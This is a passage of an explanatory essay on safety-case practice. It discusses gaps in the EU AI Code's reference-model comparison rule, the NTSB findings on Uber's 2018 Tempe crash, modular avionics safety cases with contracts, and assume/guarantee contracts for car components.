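Suppose outside experts test model A, which completes 40% of the tasks on a cyberattack benchmark. The company's next model, B, completes 41%, and the company reasonably treats the difference as minor. It then compares C with B, D with C, and so on, and each model gains another point. The tenth model after A completes 50% of the tasks, a quarter more than A, and no outside expert has had to test any model since A. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison, such as measurement error, but it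 does not explicitly require the company to add up the increases.

A chain of this kind would be less dangerous than a chain of hip implants, because the company also has to assess each model separately. It must define levels of capability for the main risks, decide which levels are acceptable and with what safeguards, and check every new model against them. If 50% on the benchmark means that the model can help with serious attacks, that assessment should reveal it even if the model differs only slightly from the previous one. But the chain can leave the assessment entirely to the company that wants to release the model.

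The AI Office might also refuse to accept the chain. The Code's measures must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A series of comparisons that lets increasingly capable models go without outside testing hardly serves that purpose. A clearer rule would require the company to compare each new model with the last one that outside experts had tested. This would limit the total increase since that test to the amount allowed for a single step.

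The Code's first condition also resembles the history of 510(k), because it admits models from before July 2025 even if nobody has assessed them under the Code, much as Congress admitted devices from before 1976. The requirement that there be no reasonable grounds for concern offers some protection, but a lack of evidence of danger is weaker support than evidence of safety. Admitting these older models should matter less as they fall behind, because a clearly more capable model cannot qualify as similar to them.

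Assessing each risk separately also allows something like a split predicate. A company could compare its model with one reference model for cyberattacks and another for manipulation. The new model might be no better at hacking than the former and no more persuasive than the latter, yet be the first to combine both abilities. Such a model could trick an employee into revealing a password and use it to break into a network. The company is supposed to look for materially different ways of causing harm, so it should find this one, but the benchmark scores would give it no reason to look.

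The Code handles a failed precedent better than the old 510(k) rules did. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference for the newer model or carry out all the duties it had skipped. In a chain of models, though, the effects may take a while to reach the last one. Suppose model C depends on B, which depends on A. B does not automatically stop being a valid reference when A does. If the company discovers only after six months that B's risks are unacceptable, it may have another six months to deal with C.

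Outsiders may find it hard to tell how often companies use the rule or how long any chain has become, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a model that qualifies is exempt from the public summary.

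## The Uber test car in Tempe: protections that relied on one another

The European code lets a company rely on the record of an older AI model. Uber also started from an existing product when it built its self-driving test cars. It installed an automated driving system in Volvo XC90s, which came with their own collision-avoidance system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was driving, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel.

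The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

### Three protections and their assumptions

| Protection | What it could do | What it depended on | On the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's automated driving system | Follow a mapped route, detect objects and brake within set limits | An operator would deal with emergencies | The operator was looking down |
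| Volvo's collision avoidance | Warn the driver, then brake for a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h) | It was switched on | It was off |
| The operator | See a hazard and brake or steer | She was watching the road | She was streaming a television show on her phone |

Volvo's functions switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons why both companies considered the systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Fortune (2018), reporting on the preliminary findings, gave a different reason, that Uber wanted to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour.

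Uber did worry about erratic behaviour, so in an emergency its own software held back its planned braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very sudden increase in braking. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but she got no alert when the delay began.

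If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limit only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

Uber told operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But it expected them to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software made an error such as misclassifying an object. Even an attentive operator could not tell whether the software was about to brake or would leave the braking to her.

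The software and the operator therefore relied on each other. Uber had designed the software to depend on the operator in an emergency. Although it was not part of the design, the operator had also come to depend on the software the rest of the time, having already completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The decision to switch off Volvo's functions depended on both kinds of reliance.

### The last six seconds

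Times in this table count back from the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this period.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | "Other", meaning an unknown object, and not moving |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane |
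| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Action suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
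| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before the software recognised an emergency, so the main failure was in predicting where she would go. The software based its predictions on an object's recent positions and on the usual goal of its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

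The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that she would cross, but only from her movement, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. Discarding an object's history did less harm when its class suggested the right path, and a missing goal mattered less when there was a history to use. For someone walking a bicycle across the middle of a road, the software had neither.

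Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk, the behaviour that made the software's predictions fail. The company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Action suppression delayed the car's response by a second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. But removing that delay would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and reaching full permitted braking from nothing took 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, or to a little over 20 mph with the looser limit Uber later adopted.

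### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its own functions switched on. It ran 20 versions, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

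These results come from the system's manufacturer, and the model assumed perfect sensors. Uber's car was also going slightly faster than the 43 mph for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Volvo's system would probably have prevented Herzberg's death.

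Leaving Volvo's system on would not have been a simple fix, because the radar interference and the missing priority rule were real problems, and two systems commanding the same brakes might have created new hazards. But the NTSB criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's functions without replacing everything they did. In some respects, Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

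The XC90 met every federal safety standard that applied to it, even with its collision avoidance off, because no standard required collision avoidance. Anyone who checked only whether the car met the standards would not have noticed that it had lost one of its protections.

### No document covered the combination

Uber made several decisions that weakened the car's protections, and each had a sensible reason when considered alone. It switched off Volvo's functions to avoid interference, and it delayed braking to avoid false alarms. In September and October 2017, it also went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, but a simpler tablet let the driver do this alone.

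Anyone reviewing one of these decisions could point to a protection that remained. The engineers who delayed the braking could rely on the operator, and the managers who removed the second operator still had the first, along with software that usually drove well. Only someone who considered the decisions together could see the weakness, and nobody had that job. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management.

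Nobody outside the company had to review the combination either. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them.

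Uber submitted its first self-assessment in November 2018, after the crash. *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a blog review, praised it for being much more detailed than usual and noted that about 90% of the companies had published no report.

### Was it the operator's fault?

A simpler explanation is that the operator was watching television. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber's rules prohibited phone use, and her training had covered jaywalkers. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and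 received probation.

Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human perception, agrees with almost everything in NTSB's report but argues that some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg, and that prosecutors should not have charged the operator. NTSB wrote only that the operator, had she been attentive, would "likely" have had enough time to react.

The operator's distraction was almost certainly a cause of the crash, but the safety argument was still flawed because Uber had no good reason to assume that she would be attentive. Decades of research in aviation and industry have found that people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail, and that they get worse at it as the machines become more reliable. So improving Uber's software could make the operator less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

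To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attentive operator catches nine in ten of the hazards that the software misses. If she looks down a third of the time and misses every hazard that appears while she does, she catches only six in ten. Four times as many hazards then get past both protections, although the software is no worse. The two units on Ariane 5 failed together because they shared an error, whereas in Tempe one protection helped cause the other to fail. The same can happen when developers put several layers of protection around an AI model.

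Uber also had direct evidence against the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although managers checked the videos from the cars infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Like the stalls that drivers reported to General Motors, these violations were counterexamples to an assumption behind the design. Uber treated each as a disciplinary matter, and during the same period it stopped putting a second operator in each car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved in the crash before it happened, and she had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

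Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. He held the operator, the regulator, Uber and Herzberg responsible in different ways, which seems the fairest reading. Uber could have foreseen that an operator would stop watching, and for a safety case that matters more than who was most at fault.

### What Uber changed

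Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed all three protections:

- Volvo's warnings and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority in which circumstances.
- Uber's software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. It allowed for jaywalkers and kept an object's history when the classification changed.
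- Each car had two operators again, and a camera sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The first change shows that the two systems could work together with more engineering. The evidence for the second is weaker. Uber reran the crash with its new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but Uber already knew what the software had to recognise. It also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but that result came from tests at up to 25 mph and may not hold at the 45 mph at which Uber had tested in Tempe.

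Uber set up a safety department under an experienced manager and started to build a safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years. Kenner (2019), its director of product safety engineering, said in June 2019 that Uber was developing a safety case to show that its vehicles were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Quartz reported that the company released its framework on 16 July 2019, called it the industry's first, and invited other developers to join.

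Safety engineers on a mailing list criticized Uber's framework. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published only goals and had not addressed the hard questions, such as what evidence would be enough. In the same discussion, Hunter (2019) was glad that Uber had made the framework public but found no supporting strategy or context. He also noticed that security and safety might conflict, because sending updates to cars quickly would close security holes, but an update could threaten safe operation as much as an intrusion could.

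Two other replies apply directly to Tempe. Alvery (2019) asked whether anything in the framework ensured that a human driver's role was within normal human capacity. Jackson (2019) wrote that designers must state their assumptions about the operating environment and assess the risk that each will prove false. A goal written without context leaves those assumptions unstated. For example, "The vehicle responds safely to emergencies" can appear in the safety case for a car with or without an operator, but it needs different evidence in each.

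### UL 4600

While NTSB was finishing its report, the standards organisation UL and the company Edge Case Research were completing UL 4600, a standard for evaluating automated vehicles through a safety case. UL published it in April 2020. It allows a developer to use a component that another company has assessed separately, but the assumptions behind that assessment must be stated, and the developer must show that they hold in the finished vehicle. (The car standard ISO 26262 has a similar rule for suppliers' parts.) Applying UL 4600 to the XC90 would have raised the questions of what Volvo's braking needed to work and which other arguments depended on it being on.

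UL 4600 is less helpful with the operator because it is mainly for vehicles that must be safe without human intervention. NTSB did not expect it to contain comprehensive guidance on road tests. J3018, a separate set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE, covered the training and oversight of test operators, but the 2015 version set no performance criteria. A developer moving from supervised tests to driverless service therefore needs to find every claim in its safety case that relied on the operator.

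Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division in early 2021, has had to deal with this. Aurora (2021) published a safety case framework for both trucks and passenger cars. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said it could adapt the same claims to different vehicles, including ones with an operator behind the wheel. In spring 2025 it began carrying freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in that seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts, though Aurora said its system did not need the person.

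It is hard to tell how widely developers followed UL 4600 in 2025 and 2026. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it, and companies are more willing to publish frameworks than complete safety cases. An outsider can see that a company cites the standard, but usually not which assumptions the company has recorded about its suppliers' parts or the people who supervise its vehicles.

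## Avionics: dividing a safety case into modules joined by contracts

Aircraft engineers have a method for recording what one safety argument assumes about another and checking those assumptions when someone joins the two. Tim Kelly set it out at the University of York in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), while the industry was changing how it builds aircraft computers.

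On older aircraft, each system, such as navigation or engine control, had its own computers. Kelly explains in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that this physical separation let engineers analyse each system by itself. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share a set of computers. Engineers can add a function without adding a computer, replace obsolete hardware more easily and move functions between computers, in some designs during a flight.

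This flexibility complicates the safety case. If each of ten functions can run on any of four computers, there are 4¹⁰ possible arrangements, or just over a million. Writing a case for every arrangement would be impractical for all but very small systems. Engineers could write a case for a single arrangement, but they would need a new one each time they moved a function, which would remove much of the benefit of IMA. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that follow the structure of the system, so that engineers could replace one module and keep the rest.

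Sharing computers also makes it harder to argue about one function alone. A faulty program might overwrite another program's memory or use up its processor time, and a broken computer might flood a shared data line with messages. Kelly's example of an IMA safety case therefore includes a module containing the argument that programs cannot interfere with one another by accident. This argument relies on features of the computer, such as hardware that keeps each program out of the others' memory, so engineers should need to write it only once. They cannot write a single argument for intended exchanges, such as one function sending another the aircraft's speed, because these depend on which functions are on board. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, add that engineers cannot easily build resilience to change into a finished system,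 so they have to think about the structure of the safety case while they are still choosing the structure of the computer.

### What a module publishes

A safety case module is a part of a safety case with a published interface, which tells people working on other modules what they can rely on and what they must provide. In Kelly's version, the interface lists:

- the claims that the module offers to others
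- the claims that still need support from some other module
- the evidence that the module presents
- the context within which its claims are meant to hold, including its assumptions
- any claims, evidence or context that it borrows from a particular named module

Kelly compares this to the "rely/guarantee" approach to specifying software, which Cassano and colleagues later recommended for safety artifacts.

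The interface can leave out most of a module's reasoning but must include all the evidence and context, even an assumption attached to a minor claim deep in the argument. Kelly cites Ariane 5 as an example of the danger of reusing a component without seeing the assumptions behind it.

Kelly added a symbol called the "away goal" to GSN for borrowed claims. ("Goal" is GSN's term for a claim.) It shows a claim and the name of the module that supports it. One of Kelly's diagrams shows an argument that a system is safe because its functions A, B and C are each safe. This reasoning works only if the functions are independent, so the diagram includes the away goal "All functions are independent", with the name of the module that contains the argument for independence. An author using the older notation might have written this claim as a one-line justification. The away goal shows that the claim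 needs its own argument and where a reviewer can find it.

### Joining two modules

To join two modules, engineers take three steps and then record the result:

1. They match goals, by looking for claims that one module needs and the other offers.
2. They check that the context and evidence of the two modules are consistent.
3. They check that whatever one module borrows from the other actually exists there.
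4. They record a contract between the modules.

In an invented example, one company writes the safety case module for a terrain warning function, which tells pilots when their aircraft is getting dangerously close to the ground. Another company writes the module for the computer that this function shares with other functions.

| Interface entry | Terrain warning | Shared computer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim offered | Pilots get at least 20 seconds' warning before they would hit the ground | Every program runs at least once every 50 milliseconds |
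| Support needed | The warning program runs at least once every 100 milliseconds | The power supply stays within its limits |
| Evidence | Simulated flights towards mountains | Timing tests with eight programs loaded |
| Context | The equipment bay is between −20 and 55 °C | The equipment bay is between 0 and 40 °C |

The goals match, because a program that runs every 50 milliseconds meets a limit of 100. The warning company has also followed Kelly's advice to ask for the least it can accept rather than what it would prefer. If it had asked for 20 milliseconds as a precaution, it would have ruled out a suitable computer.

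The contexts conflict, though. An aircraft that has stood in the desert sun may take off with its equipment bay at 50 °C. The warning company claims that pilots will still get their warning, but the computer company's argument covers only temperatures up to 40 °C, perhaps because the processor slows down when it overheats.

In general, if one argument holds under conditions C₁ and the other under conditions C₂, the combined argument holds only where they overlap, written C₁ ∩ C₂. Here that is from 0 to 40 °C. Some overlap is not enough, because the conditions in which the aircraft actually flies, R, must all lie inside it:

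R ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂

In Kelly's example, one module assumes a temperature of 10 to 20 °C and another assumes 20 to 30 °C. The two assumptions hold together only at exactly 20 °C, and an aircraft can't be limited to operating at a single temperature.

The computer company could repeat its tests at temperatures from −20 to 55 °C, the aircraft builder could control the bay's temperature, or the airline could ground the aircraft when the bay is too hot or too cold. Any of these would repair the combined argument, but a different organisation would pay for each.

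If the computer passes the wider tests, the engineers can write the contract, which lists the modules, the matched goals, the context and evidence they have judged consistent, and the references they have checked. If the airline later wants a computer from another supplier, the engineers can use the contract to see what the new one must do. As long as it runs the warning program every 100 milliseconds over the same range of temperatures, and its own context fits, they can leave the terrain warning module unchanged.

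### How far a contract contains a change

Kelly tested the idea on paper with a small safety case of four modules: one for the whole system, one each for applications A and B, and one for the interactions between them. If engineers rewrite application A but still meet its contracts, they have to revise only A's module. If the new A exchanges data with B differently, they must also revise the interaction module. A change to how the computer manages memory could affect all four modules, because it might let the applications interfere with each other in new ways.

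In Kelly's larger IMA example, which has 14 modules, modifying an application affects one module. Adding an application requires a new module and changes to two existing ones. These counts come from reasoning about the design, not from upgrading a real aircraft. They also don't measure effort, since some modules may take much more work than others.

A contract protects only the properties written into it. The heavier hospital door would have met any contract that covered infection but not sound.

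### Why checking the context is the hard step

An engineer matching goals knows what to look for, because the unsupported claim shows what support is missing. Checking context is harder, because any assumption in one module might conflict with any assumption in another. Fourteen modules form 91 pairs. If each module lists ten items of context, each pair requires 100 comparisons, for a total of 9,100. A fifteenth module adds 1,400.

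Comparing every pair of modules can still miss a conflict. Suppose three functions each assume they will get 40% of the processor's time. Any two of these assumptions can be true together, but all three would require 120%. In Kelly's procedure, engineers join two modules first and then compare the third with the combined result, which can reveal the conflict if they add up the shares.

Context also comes in forms that are hard to compare. One module may contain a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each component could fail and what would happen. Another may contain a fault tree, which works back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The same failure can appear in both, with different assumptions about it. Kelly also notes that an analysis may treat two parts as independent without stating this, while a system model in another module shows that one depends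 on the other.

The most difficult assumptions are the ones nobody has written down. Suppose technicians always switch off the maintenance recorder before timing tests on the ground, but in flight it always runs and slows the other programs. Neither interface in the terrain example mentions the recorder, so the engineers could complete every comparison, find no conflict and sign the contract. A later reviewer might then rely on the contract and look no further. A test with the computer in its flight setup would have a much better chance of revealing the problem, as a realistic test would have done for Ariane 5.

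Dividing a safety case can also leave gaps between the modules. Kelly warns that two teams may each assume the other is dealing with a safety objective. Kelly does not expect arguments about the parts to form a complete safety case when joined, and wants engineers to write separate modules about combined effects and interactions. A modular safety case can therefore address the behaviour of the whole system, at least for interactions that people have thought of.

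### The avionics trials

In 2006 Britain's Ministry of Defence paid the Industrial Avionics Working Group to try Kelly's method on a real aircraft system. The group, which dates from 1979, is a consortium of aerospace companies including BAE Systems and General Dynamics. It wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was buying, as Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. Other engineers wrote a conventional safety case for the same software, so the aircraft did not depend on the trial's success.

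The group began by listing changes that the aircraft was likely to need during its life, such as new functions, repairs and replacements for obsolete hardware. It drew the boundaries between modules so that as few modules as possible would be affected by each change. Then it recorded what every relevant software component guaranteed and what that guarantee depended on. For example, component A might guarantee G₁ if D₁ is true, and component B might guarantee G₂ if D₂ and D₃ are both true. If G₁ is enough to make D₂ true, the engineers can link the two:

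- D₁ → G₁
- G₁ → D₂
- D₂ ∧ D₃ → G₂
- Therefore D₁ ∧ D₃ → G₂

Fenn (2013) called the result a "daisy chain". The chain still needs something to make D₁ and D₃ true, and it fails if B also depends on a fourth condition that nobody has listed. The group looked for dependencies by hand and considered this good enough for this system. It thought engineers would need a more formal method for a system with higher risks.

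Many of the modules contained only an argument that a component would meet its guarantees, with no claim about safety. The argument that the system was safe appeared only when the group put the modules together.

#### What the group changed

Kelly had recorded contracts in tables, which did not work well in practice. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the group was unsure what the tables should cover. A table could state that a claim in one module supported a claim in another, but had no place to explain why. The tables were also separate from the GSN diagrams, so readers of the argument could not see the links.

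Away goals were visible in the diagrams, but each one named a particular claim in a particular module, so a change to the supporting argument could force engineers to edit every module that referred to it. The group therefore turned the contract into a small GSN module. The module that needs support refers to the contract, which refers to the module providing that support and contains the argument that the support is adequate. If the supporting argument changes, engineers can often update only the contract.

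In the group's example, a contract looks sound but is not. The applications module relies on the claim that the computer prevents unwanted communication between programs. The computer's module supplies the claim that the computer keeps programs in separate partitions, or sealed-off areas. The two claims seem to match, but a note lower in the computer's argument limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q. The argument therefore does not show that a program running in a third partition is sealed off.

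Context in GSN normally applies downwards, but here a restriction near the bottom limits what the claim at the top can support. The group therefore required each contract to collect the context attached to a claim, the context inherited from above and any restrictions from below.

The trial also led the group to reconsider what a context check should test. Kelly wanted the combined context to be consistent, but the modules often described different things. The computer's context might include operating system modes that the applications module's developers had never heard of. The two contexts would differ but not necessarily conflict. Fenn and colleagues proposed checking whether the supporting claim is good enough throughout the context of the claim that needs it. They still required that all the context could be true at the same time.

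In the terrain example, an engineer would ask whether the computer runs the warning program on time from −20 to 55 °C. That question is easier to answer than whether two long lists are consistent, and it gives the engineer a reason to look for conditions that neither list mentions. The group still concluded that context compatibility needed further work.

#### What the trials showed about cost

In their own analysis, the companies found that the cost of recertifying a changed system depended on the size of the system, except for the most trivial changes. According to Fenn and colleagues, for many changes, recertification cost about as much as the original certification, or more. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

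The trial did not show whether modular safety cases save money. Having two safety cases for the same software was a rare chance to compare methods, of a kind that Habli and his co-authors doubted industry would pay for. But Fenn and colleagues give no hours or costs for either version. Most of the savings would have come later, when engineers changed the software, and the group had not finished its procedure for handling changes. It concluded only that the modular approach was feasible.

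The group expected extra work at the start, mainly to identify all the dependencies. It therefore recommended the approach for large, complex systems that will need many foreseeable changes. For a small system, any savings might not make up for the initial work.

The group later turned its method into a full process and tested it in further trials. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat found that the process still lacked detailed guidance on tracing the effects of a change. They had already suggested recording which version of each document engineers used to produce a piece of evidence, so that a program could flag any evidence based on an old version. After a new reliability test, for example, the program could flag the failure analysis that used the old result, and then the fault tree that used that analysis.

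This would save engineers a lot of searching, but they would still have to judge whether the flagged evidence supports its claim. The program would also miss a change that nobody had documented, such as an airline starting to fly from hotter airports.

### What formal rules can check

GSN began as an informal notation, and its standard left room for different interpretations of modules and contracts. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who developed safety case software at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried to remove this ambiguity in *Towards a Formal Basis for Modular Safety Cases* (2015). They treated an argument as a graph of claims, evidence and context joined by links. They then defined when a module is well formed, how contracts connect modules, and which parts of a module other modules may refer to.

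A program can check rules like these. It could find an away goal that refers to a deleted claim or to one that its owner has kept private. It can also follow the links between individual claims to distinguish circular reasoning from cases where two modules support each other through separate branches, which is not circular.

But the rules cover only the form of an argument. Such a program treats "the equipment bay is between 0 and 40 °C" as text in a context node and accepts it if the node is in a permitted place, whatever temperature the other module assumes. To detect the conflict automatically, engineers would have to translate both statements into logic or numbers. That is easy for temperatures but much harder for a phrase like "normal operation", and someone would have to judge whether the translation was faithful. In the example of the nurses' visits to the hospital room, they would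 also have to add the fact neither team had written down.

### Combining confidence across modules

A module can be well formed and still have weak evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a way to calculate how confidence in the evidence carries through to the top claim. (This is Jessica Kelly of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, not Tim Kelly.) They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three numbers add up to 1. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are usually:

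- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In subjective logic, 18 successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Before any tests, uncertainty is 1. The method can therefore distinguish an untested system from one that has failed half its tests, whereas a single probability could be 50% for both.

To represent doubt about the reasoning itself, every link in the argument gets two further opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if it is false. In Herd and colleagues' small example, even perfect evidence produces a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each step adds some uncertainty. More realistic evidence produces a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

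The method offers two ways to treat an assumption. Suppose the terrain team assigns a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 to the claim that the computer will run the warning program on time if the bay is between 0 and 40 °C. One option is to keep the temperature condition attached to the claim, so that everyone who uses the claim also sees the condition. This is the safer choice when modules pass between companies.

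The team can also account for the assumption in the number itself. Suppose that, for a given take-off, it has a belief of 0.7 that the bay will be within the range and a disbelief of 0.3. If it has no idea how the computer behaves outside the range, its belief that the program will run on time falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and its uncertainty rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. A reader can tell from the higher uncertainty that something is missing, but can no longer tell what.

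The calculation does not check whether two assumptions are compatible. Suppose one team assumes that the bay stays below 20 °C and another assumes that it stays above 25 °C, each with a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The rule for combining independent claims, with the usual starting value of one half for each, gives a belief of 0.87 that both are true, but the correct value is zero because the assumptions contradict each other. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their rules require independent evidence and that real arguments often break this condition, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset. Engineers therefore have to find conflicts and shared sources before they calculate.

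Engineers also have to supply the opinions. Herd and colleagues' example has only seven claims and three pieces of evidence, but its supporting links need six pairs of opinions about the reasoning, all given the same illustrative values. In a real safety case, engineers would have to estimate each pair from data or ask experts. Practitioners already say they don't use such methods mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance.

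## Cars and railways: assuring a part before its final use is known

The engineers in the avionics trial knew which aircraft their safety case was for. A company that makes brake controllers may start work before any carmaker has ordered one, and may later sell the same controller to several carmakers. It can't write a complete safety case, because the controller's safety depends on a car that nobody has designed yet. It has to write down its assumptions about the car and leave the carmaker to check them.

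ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part developed before its final use is known. Sljivo (2018) explains how this differs from the usual process in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*. Engineers normally start with a function of the whole vehicle, such as braking. They identify the hazards, set a safety goal for each one, and work down to requirements for individual pieces of hardware and software. A supplier that doesn't know which vehicle will use its part can't analyse that vehicle's hazards. Instead, it writes down assumptions about the safety requirements a car would probably place on the part and what the rest of the car would provide, and develops the part on the basis of those assumptions.

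When a carmaker buys the part, it compares the assumed requirements with the real ones to confirm that each assumption holds in its car. If one does not, the carmaker has to work out what the mismatch affects. In 2014, Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, found that the standard noted the need to manage mismatched assumptions but gave no guidance on how. They recommended resolving mismatches in the design before those in the argument, because a design change sends engineers back to the hazard analysis and may make any argument already repaired useless.

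### Contracts as logic

Engineers can write a supplier's assumptions and promises as an assume/guarantee contract. The contract (A, G) means that the component provides guarantee G if its environment satisfies assumption A.

The idea comes from programming. Early contracts, like the one Jézéquel and Meyer proposed for Ariane 5's software, specify only what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. That is enough if only one program is running. When several programs share data, one can change the data while another is using it. Computer scientists therefore added rely/guarantee rules to specify how much interference each program can tolerate and how much it may cause. Parts that share a car's network need the same kind of rule.

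Suppose a car has n components in a setting S. Their contracts fit together if two conditions hold:

- S ∧ (the guarantees of the other components) → Aᵢ, for every component i
- S ∧ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ → what the car needs

Each component's assumption must follow from the setting and from what the other components guarantee, and all the guarantees together must be enough to meet the car's requirements. Software can check both conditions if engineers write the contracts in a suitable logical language. In one of Sljivo's examples, a component's output is valid as long as its two inputs stay positive and never differ by more than 0.1.

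### A new camera on the brake network

In an invented example, a sensor on the brake pedal sends messages over the car's network to a brake controller. The controller needs up to 20 milliseconds after a message arrives to apply the brakes. The network carries one message at a time, and each takes 1 millisecond. At most nine other messages can be ahead of a pedal message, so it arrives within 9 + 1 = 10 milliseconds.

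The carmaker then adds a camera to the same network:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Network | At most nine messages are waiting ahead of a pedal message | A pedal message arrives within 10 ms |
| Brake controller | A pedal message arrives within 10 ms | The brakes act within 30 ms of the sensor sending it |
| New camera | The power supply stays within its limits | The camera never has more than four messages waiting |

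With the camera, 13 messages can be waiting ahead of a pedal message, which may then take 14 milliseconds to arrive. The network's assumption is now false, so nothing supports the brake controller's assumption. The carmaker can no longer rely on the 30 milliseconds, even though nobody has changed the brakes.

A test drive could easily miss this problem. If the sensor sends 50 messages a second and one in a million is late, a late message occurs about once every five and a half hours of driving. Adding up the figures in the contracts reveals the problem.

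The contract doesn't cover a message that takes 14 milliseconds, so the carmaker can't assume that the brakes will just act 4 milliseconds late, which at 100 km/h is a distance of 11 centimetres. The controller might instead discard the message as out of date and wait for the next one, or treat the sensor as failed and switch to a backup mode. The carmaker has to ask the supplier what the controller would do.

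It can then repair the mismatch in several ways:

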